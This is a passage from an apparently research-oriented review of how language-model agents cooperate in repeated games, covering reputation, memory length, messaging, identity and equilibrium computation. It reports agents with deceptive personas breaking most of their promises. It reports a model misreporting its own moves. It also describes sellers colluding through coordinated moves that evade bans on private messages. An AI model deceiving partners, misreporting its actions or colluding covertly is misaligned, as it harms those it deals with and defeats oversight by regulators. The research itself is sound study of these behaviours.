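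With changing partners, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions, and almost none mentioned reciprocity. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Partners without a record appear only in the first round, before anyone has been exploited, so in later rounds the models may have been reacting to their own earlier experiences.

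Gossip worked much better in Zhu and colleagues' study. Without it, their four reasoning models never helped in the open-ended donor game, and the highest helping rate among the chat models was GPT-4o Mini's 36%. With public messages and δ = 0.99, rates ranged from 60% to 100%. However, their setup was more favourable to gossip than CoopEval's. The benefit of helping was five times its cost, compared with twice the cost in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. Each group also ran on a single model, so reciprocators didn't face habitual defectors from another developer, and agents could read the whole public log, whereas CoopEval's saw only three rounds.

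Zhu and colleagues tested what the messages contributed by replacing each one with a 0 or a 1. In one version, the agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning; in the other, the signals had no agreed meaning.

| Model | Messages | Signals with agreed meaning | Signals without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 56% | 3% |
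| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 36% | 19% |

When signals had no agreed meaning, o4-mini reasoned that it had no reason to help, because a signal nobody could interpret would bring no future reward. Agents could in theory agree on a meaning for any set of labels themselves, but most of these models depended on an existing meaning, either from the instructions or from ordinary words such as praise and criticism.

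Zhu and colleagues also tested whether gossip still works when some agents lie. They added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. Most models still earned more than these attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience. Some models did worse when donors could also report on themselves. Qwen3-235B never helped and reported its move truthfully only 36% of the time. It reasoned that if the recipient contradicted its report, others might not know whom to believe. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 always helped and told the truth.

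The same mechanism worked in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers could save money by supplying poor products. When buyers could post reviews, the share of high-quality products from DeepSeek's reasoning model rose from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o Mini it rose only from 0% to 13%.

### What a longer memory does

If players see every move accurately, a longer record can't rule out cooperation, because they can always agree to ignore the older part, but language models don't necessarily do so. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in the same four types of dilemma for up to 500 rounds. Copies of one model played each other, knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and saw between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows the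 percentage of cooperative moves in some of these combinations.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 26 | 89 | 35 | 8 |
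| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1 | 51 | 32 | 10 |

Showing agents a short history of past moves helped cooperation in almost every case, since agents that can't see past moves can't reciprocate, but lengthening that history could reduce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, five of the seven models cooperated nearly all the time at every history length from 1 to 80. Llama-3.3-70B did so in three of the four games, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game. History length affected every model in at least one game.

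CoopEval tested memory over only two to four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and found no clear effect with repetition. This fits Liu and colleagues' results, in which most models were also stable in that game.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models were reacting to the prompt's length or its content. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in view but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but less so when they kept more of the real history. The models were therefore reacting mainly to the prompt's content, and they gave weight to old defections as well as recent ones.

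When agents see a record of the last 80 rounds instead of the last two, a single defection stays in it for 80 rounds, along with the retaliation it provoked, so the agents keep finding new reasons to distrust each other. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which too long a memory reduced cooperation among people as well.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned before choosing and 100% when it answered immediately. This was the model's largest gap in any game, so the usual effect is smaller. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model list past defections, which makes another easier to justify.

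They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead. Pairing such agents with each other can't distinguish these two effects. A match against a persistent defector would show whether the model still protects itself.

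An owner who shortens an agent's record of past rounds may make the agent easier to exploit, unless the other owner does the same. When a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw two rounds played the trust game with one that saw 80, the agent with the shorter record cooperated 28 percentage points more often.

### Mistakes and messages

Early studies disagreed about how language models respond to a defection. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues in which models cooperated in repeated games but often refused to forgive a defection. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nicoló Fontana and colleagues in which earlier models were more forgiving than people and retaliated less. In newer results, the same model can become more or less forgiving when researchers change what it can see or say, which suggests that neither tendency is fixed.

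*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* tests a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B played with the standard payoffs, and the computer reversed 10% of their moves. The agents were told that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another, though every game actually lasted 30 rounds. They also knew that players sometimes made unintended moves, but not which ones.

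A continuation probability of 0.7 is above δ*, the patience threshold for a game without noise. With this many mistakes, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but barely. Two grim-trigger players would each expect a discounted average of about 2.40 a round, compared with 2.30 for a player that defected in the first round and then returned to grim trigger. Their cooperation would last only about five rounds before a mistake ended it, so players in a 30-round game need to forgive.

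The researchers gave each agent one of three hidden personas. Neutral agents maximised their payoff, benevolent agents avoided deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents had instructions to mislead. Each pairing played 15 games without messages and 15 in which each agent could choose its move and then send one sentence for the other to read before the next round.

Messages made neutral agents more forgiving. After a round of mutual defection, they returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Without messages, their play most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat that answer a defection with more than one of their own. With messages, it was closer to forgiving versions. In one game, after mutual defection, an agent wrote that it hoped both could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in the next round.

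Messages between agents help only if they are true. Neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents none and deceptive agents 84%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the victims could respond by defecting. In simulations of selection among the three personas, benevolent agents took over most often when agents could exchange messages, and deceptive agents always died out. Without messages, neutral agents were the most likely to take over, and deceptive agents survived in some simulations.

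In a four-player game, messages had the opposite effect. Each agent chose between harvesting apples and cleaning up pollution that would eventually destroy the supply. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 apples a round without messages and 7.1 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.1 to 1.4 each. The deceptive agent often promised to clean but harvested instead, and the others cleaned more. They could not withhold the benefits of cleaning from it without also losing those benefits themselves.

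The honest agents' success in the prisoner's dilemma depends partly on their instructions. The experiment used only one fairly small model, and the most honest and most dishonest agents behaved that way because the researchers told them to. A stronger model that simply maximised its payoff might lie when lying increased it, so the neutral persona's record doesn't guarantee that other agents will be as honest.

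### Competition between groups

Some researchers think people cooperate even with strangers because their ancestors both interacted repeatedly within groups and competed with other groups. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tests whether a similar effect appears in three small reasoning models. Six copies of a model played a tournament of prisoner's dilemmas, and an agent could leave a match early. In one condition, every agent played every other individually. In another, the agents formed two teams of three and played only the rival team. In the third, they played both teammates and rivals.

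Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, both overall and in the first round against an unidentified opponent. The third model, Cogito, was an exception and cooperated often when it faced only the rival team. Tonini and Galke think Cogito may have understood the game less well.

Either rivalry or the agents' goals could have caused this result, because the researchers changed both. Individual players aimed for the highest personal score, teams that met only rivals aimed for the highest group score, and agents in the combined condition aimed for both. Under the standard payoffs given in the prompt, two teammates earn 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent aiming for the highest group score therefore faces no dilemma with a teammate and should cooperate even if they meet only once and have no rival team. A control condition with a shared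 group score but no rival team would separate the two explanations.

### Familiar games and unfamiliar ones

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may be repeating standard advice instead of working out what to do. Tewolde and colleagues removed the games' names and called the actions A0 and A1. Tonini and Galke also used neutral labels. Neutral labels prevent a model from reacting to the word "cooperate", but it could still recognise the game from the payoffs.

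Some evidence suggests that familiarity with a game helps models. CoopEval's models performed best overall in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or common in the training data. Liu and colleagues' models were also least affected by long histories in that game. But the public goods game is also a textbook example, and repetition helped much less there. CoopEval's highest score with repetition came from the version of the trust game in which both players move at once. Tewolde and colleagues believe nobody had tested AI agents on it before, so memorised play is a less likely explanation for that result.

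Tewolde and colleagues also tested the models on a stag hunt, in which neither player gains by defecting on a cooperator, using the same prompt format as for the four dilemmas. With changing partners and a basic record, the average payoff in the stag hunt was 4.96 out of 5, but under the same arrangement the models were far from full cooperation in all four dilemmas. The models were evidently responding to the temptation to defect, not just to the prompt format.

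Zhu and colleagues' experiment with signals shows a different kind of dependence on training. A model that hasn't memorised a game can still know that praise is good and that people avoid those with bad reputations. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' cooperation may rely partly on such knowledge. This could help agents that communicate in ordinary language, but agents that exchange only numbers or codes might cooperate less than these experiments suggest.

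The dilemma would be harder for models to recognize if the setting changed as well as the labels. Paliskara and colleagues' office scenarios change both, and they test newer models than CoopEval, whose newest models date from late 2025. But the scenarios weren't designed to measure how agents treat a partner that has exploited them before, so they don't show whether a model that reciprocates in the prisoner's dilemma would also reciprocate in an office setting.

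## What the models assume about the players

Repeated-game theory describes players who recognise each other, know what they want and make their own choices. People in a laboratory roughly fit this description, but software often doesn't. An owner can clear an agent's memory, replace the model behind it or run a hundred copies at once. Some of these differences undermine cooperation, while others make it easier than the theory predicts.

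### The same player comes back

Retaliation deters a player only if whoever decides today also bears the later loss and the victim can recognise the culprit. Suppose an owner retires its agent every Friday and installs a new one on Monday. If the agent cares only about its own reward, it faces a known last round each week, and later retaliation can't deter it from defecting in that round. Retaliation can still deter an agent that works for its owner's long-run profit, provided that partners hold the new agent responsible for what the old one did.

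An agent's record of cooperation loses some of its value when the model behind the agent changes. The record can still deter defection, because an owner whose agent defects would lose future cooperation, but it no longer predicts behaviour well. Fifty cooperative rounds with one model give a partner little evidence of how the next model will behave, so cooperating becomes riskier again after every update.

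Cooperation suffers more when an agent can freely return under a new name, because it can defect, drop the name and find a partner who knows nothing about it. With the standard payoffs, it collects 5 a round for as long as strangers open with cooperation. Partners can protect themselves by making newcomers wait, with both sides defecting for the first two rounds of any relationship. A defector then gains 2 but earns 1 instead of 3 in each of the first two rounds with its next partner, so defecting isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 0.62. A two-round punishment has the same threshold, but the waiting period also lowers the payoffs of honest newcomers.

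At δ = 0.9, a fee of about 2.2 for each new name cancels the gain from defecting and starting again. An honest agent pays the fee only once, and the fee is less than the 3.8 the agent would lose in missed cooperation from the two-round wait.

Many copies of an agent can also share one name. Suppose ten copies each deal with a different partner, and all ten partners see a shared record. If one copy defects, the owner gains 2 in that round but loses 20 in every later round, so the owner would want this only if δ were below 1/11. If all ten copies defect at once, the owner gains 20 and then loses 20 in every later round, so the threshold returns to 0.5. A shared name therefore adds a deterrent against isolated defections but not against a coordinated one.

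Cooperation fell when partners changed, both among the language models in CoopEval and among Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners. Agents in these experiments couldn't escape their records by taking new names, so the experiments don't measure how much harm changing names does.

### Patience is a single number

The formulas use one δ, but several things have to survive until the next round for a defection to be punished. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the task continues, a 90% chance that the agent then meets the same partner, and an 80% chance that this partner still has its record. If these chances are independent, the effective discount factor is

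0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684.

This value is above both the patience threshold of 0.5 and the δ* of 0.6, so cooperation is an equilibrium and also the less risky choice. But it is well below the 0.871 required for cooperation with an observation lag of four rounds. Punishment then starts five rounds after the defection, and there is only a 15% chance that everything is still in place by that point.

The table shows how the picture changes as more of the record survives.

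| What survives | Effective δ | Longest lag that allows cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| All three chances as above | 0.684 | None |
| Partners never lose their records | 0.855 | 3 rounds |
| New partners also see the record and act on it | 0.95 | 12 rounds |

Multiplying is wrong if the losses tend to coincide. For instance, if every change of partner also wiped the record, the 10% would be included in the 20%, and the effective δ would be 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

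The developer of a reinforcement learner sets its discount factor, δ, before training, and that value may not match how long the agent's relationships last.

The two players may also differ in patience, though Burkov and Chaib-draa note that most research on repeated games assumes they don't. Suppose one agent has a δ of 0.9 and the other, which its owner often resets, has a δ of 0.4. They can't cooperate in every round because the impatient agent would defect. But they can cooperate in every other round if the patient agent also cooperates in the rounds between, when the impatient agent defects. With the standard payoffs and a threat of permanent defection, the impatient agent values this arrangement at 5.95 and an immediate defection at 5.67, so it complies. It averages 4 a round, while the patient agent averages only 1.5, which is still more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.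 An agent can thus get better terms by being hard to deter, and an owner might even gain by resetting its agent more often.

### Players know the payoffs and pursue them

The payoffs T, R, P and S are supposed to measure what the players want. A language model's aims depend on its training, its operator's instructions and the user's prompt, and those aims may not match the points in the experiment or the money at stake.

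A simple model of this has an agent add w times its partner's payoff to its own. With w = 0.2, mutual cooperation is worth 3.6 to the agent instead of 3, while exploiting a cooperator is still worth 5. If both agents use this w, the patience threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.37. An operator that tells its agent to outperform a rival creates a negative w. At w = −0.5 the threshold rises to 0.78, and at w = −1, where only the difference between the payoffs counts, no δ below 1 sustains cooperation.

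Too much concern for the partner can undermine cooperation. Above w = 0.25, the agent would rather cooperate with a defector than defect as well, so its threat to retaliate isn't credible. A selfish partner who knows this can exploit the agent indefinitely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's losses in CoopEval's public goods game with contracts may be an example, but the results come from one game and vary widely, so they aren't conclusive.

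CoopEval also gives some evidence that models pursue the payoffs in the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models justified most of their decisions at least partly by their own gain, as the prompts had instructed. But the reasons a model writes may not be what caused its decision, and an agent at work rarely receives a payoff table. Tewolde and colleagues point out that prompts and training that make models kinder work only if users and developers choose to apply them. An owner whose agent keeps losing to less generous agents has a reason to stop using them.

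The stated payoffs can also mislead when one of the players is a person. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulate games between AI agents that maximise their expected payoff and people who follow prospect theory, a leading psychological model of choice. In this model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a typical person weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

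The effect on cooperation depends on the reference point. A person who has come to expect 3 a round experiences mutual defection as a loss, and with this weighting the patience threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.31. For a person who expects 1 a round, the patience threshold stays at 0.5, but getting 0 from a defector counts as a loss, so δ* rises from 0.6 to 0.68. This calculation leaves out the theory's other main feature, that people overweight small probabilities. Waldner and colleagues note that with such distortions, a game may have no Nash equilibrium in the usual sense.

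### Players can work out an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a poor prediction if the players can't find it. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, showed that two players can do so in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Their method puts the folk theorem to practical use. When both players can do better than their minimax payoffs, it works roughly as follows:

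1. Calculate the lowest payoff that each player can force on the other. With two players, this amounts to solving a zero-sum game, for which fast methods exist.
2. Find a mix of outcomes that gives both players more than this.
3. Turn the mix into a repeating schedule of moves, and punish any departure from it with the moves found in step 1.

The resulting strategies need only a limited number of internal states. Littman and Stone measure payoffs by their long-run average, without discounting, so an agent with a δ of 0.684 can't use the method to determine whether it is patient enough.

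With three or more players, finding an equilibrium can be much harder. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that the problem is PPAD-hard, even for an approximate equilibrium. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Finding an equilibrium of a single-round game between two players is one of the hardest problems in this class.

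The proof adds a third player, the kibitzer, to any two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the others and names an alternative move. If that move would have earned more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference; if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. The kibitzer can therefore profit unless the other two are playing an equilibrium of the original game. Payoffs add up to zero and each player can guarantee itself zero, so there is no surplus to reward cooperation with. Repeating the game doesn't make an equilibrium easier to find, and any fast method for finding one in the three-player game would also find one in the original game.

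Punishment is also hard to calculate. Borgs and colleagues construct games in which two players can hold a third to a certain payoff only if the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method for that either.

These results concern the worst case, and dilemmas are usually much easier. In a public goods game, each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many others contribute. The harshest punishment is for everyone to stop contributing, which an agent can see without any calculation. Hardness matters more for agents in unfamiliar games with many possible moves. It also casts doubt on general-purpose learning, because Borgs and colleagues show that with three or more players, no efficient learning rule can be the best reply to itself in every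 game unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but not its pessimistic conclusion. Borgs and colleagues require that no player could gain by any deviation, even one that would take impractically long to compute. Halpern and colleagues consider only deviations that a player with realistic computing power could carry out. They also let players remember earlier calculations and use public-key encryption, which allows players to exchange secrets over an open channel. Under these conditions, an approximate equilibrium can always be found in polynomial time.

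In this equilibrium, the players follow an agreed schedule until one of them deviates. The others then send each other an encrypted random number through their moves alone and use it to coordinate their punishment. The deviator sees every move but can't predict the next one. In a second version, which also rules out empty threats, the punishment ends after a while and the players regularly change their encryption keys.

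If each move carries one bit, sending a 256-bit key takes 256 rounds, and a punishment that starts so late would deter only a very patient player. Agents with a private channel could exchange the key at once.

Recent work still treats PPAD-hardness as strong evidence that no fast method exists. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) extends this hardness to an equilibrium concept that many theorists had considered easier. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) finds it even in two-player games where the state changes and strategies depend only on the current state. By contrast, *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (Mansour and colleagues, 2009) gives a fast method for finding approximate equilibria in games where any number of players take turns.

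Assumptions about computational hardness can turn out to be false. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models refuted one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. Borgs and colleagues' result doesn't depend on that hypothesis. Halpern and colleagues assume only that some form of public-key encryption is secure, and Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the latest AI results on encryption pose no immediate danger.

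A fast method for solving all NP problems would break such encryption, but it would also solve every problem in PPAD, so players could then find an equilibrium without encryption. Whether such a method exists was still an open question in December 2026, as Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) assumes that the computation a strategy requires reduces the player's payoff. Some games then have no equilibrium, but cooperation in a game with a known end becomes easier to explain. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in the last of 50 rounds gains 2, which at δ = 0.9 is worth about 0.01 at the start. If counting the rounds reduces the payoff by more than that, a player does better to cooperate throughout.

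### Players choose independently

The argument for defecting in a single round compares two payoffs while holding the other player's move fixed. Holding it fixed is questionable if both agents run the same model. Two copies that receive the same prompt and respond deterministically will make the same move, so neither can exploit the other.

Random sampling and different instructions usually make the match less exact. If p is the chance that the other agent makes the same move, an agent that cooperates can expect a payoff of 3p, and one that defects can expect p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, as this calculation does. Critics argue that the choice has no influence on the copy, so defecting yields 1 or 2 more whatever the copy does.

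In a repeated game, copies have an advantage that doesn't depend on this dispute. If an agent knows that it uses grim trigger and that its partner is a copy with the same instructions, it can be almost sure that the partner uses grim trigger too. This removes the doubt about the partner's strategy that raises δ* above the patience threshold, so with the standard payoffs a δ of 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation, instead of 0.6. But a defector could gain by posing as a copy, and an operator can change how a model behaves without changing the model.

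Similarity is harmful when agents need to act differently, as when Ezaki and colleagues' agents all crowded onto the same road. Copies may also overlook the same mistakes, which would make them poor at monitoring each other.

Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners learned to cooperate more easily because they shared one table of estimates, and many language-model experiments also pair a model with itself. Results from such copies may be weak evidence of how agents from different companies behave. CoopEval's pairings of different models are a better guide.

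### Players expect the same equilibrium

Two agents can both be willing to cooperate and still fail because they follow different rules for doing so. Suppose agent A punishes any defection by defecting for two rounds, ignores what its partner does in those rounds, and then cooperates again. Agent B plays tit-for-tat, copying A's previous move. They cooperate until B defects once by mistake and A punishes it for two rounds. When A returns to cooperating, B copies A's last defection, so A punishes B again and the cycle repeats.

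| Round | A's move | B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect (mistake) | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

In round 4, A has finished its punishment, but B defects in response to A's defection in round 3. A treats this as a new offence, and the three-round pattern repeats until another mistake breaks it. Both average 2 a round. Two copies of A would have returned to full cooperation after two rounds of punishment, and two copies of B would have averaged 2.5.

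Agents can also disagree about what counts as cooperation. For example, two agents might have a choice of two plans for a joint job. The first plan gives them 6 and 2, the second gives them 3.5 each, and without agreement each gets 1. An agent designed to maximise the total picks the first plan, because 8 is more than 7. An agent designed to maximise the product of both players' gains over 1 picks the second, because 2.5 × 2.5 is more than 5 × 1. Clifton and Riché list both measures as reasonable ways to define joint welfare. If each agent insists on its own plan and punishes the other for departing from it, both get 1, which is worse for both than either plan.

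Making the players more rational doesn't solve this problem, because each of these outcomes can be part of an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation records, mediators and contracts can each sustain any outcome that is better for all players than an equilibrium of the single-round game. The proof doesn't determine which outcome the players will choose.

In Clifton and Riché's construction, owners agree on a measure before they deploy their agents. This only moves the bargaining to an earlier stage, where each owner would prefer a measure that favours its own agent. Several outcomes may also be equally good by the agreed measure. In their experiments, Clifton and Riché had to add a tie-breaking rule to the training so that their agents would settle on the same one.

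### What designers can change

The operator of the platform where agents meet controls many of these conditions. It can tie each identity to an owner instead of a model version, so that an update doesn't erase the agent's history. It can also store the record itself, so that the record survives a partner's reset. In the example where δ is 0.684, a lasting record that new partners can see raises δ to 0.95. Each identity could also include the agent's model and cooperation rule, though partners would need some way to verify this information.

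Tewolde and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether an agent's record should show only what it did or also whom it was dealing with. Simple records describe human behaviour better but can't distinguish retaliation from exploitation. However, fuller records lowered cooperation in CoopEval. A platform could perhaps mark a defection as retaliation when the partner had defected first, so that agents wouldn't have to work through each other's histories.

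Lasting identities and accurate shared records also help sellers keep prices high, because they make any undercutting easy to detect and punish. A ban on private messages may not be enough to prevent this, since the players in Halpern and colleagues' model coordinate through their moves alone.

A platform could show the records to customers and regulators but not to competitors, though this works only where competitors can't look up each other's prices. It could also delay the records. If sellers faced the standard payoffs, set prices once a day and had a δ of 0.95, a lag of 13 days would be just enough to make steady collusion impossible. With a δ of 0.999, the lag would have to be nearly two years. When the evidence is noisy, late or batched reports may instead help patient sellers collude.
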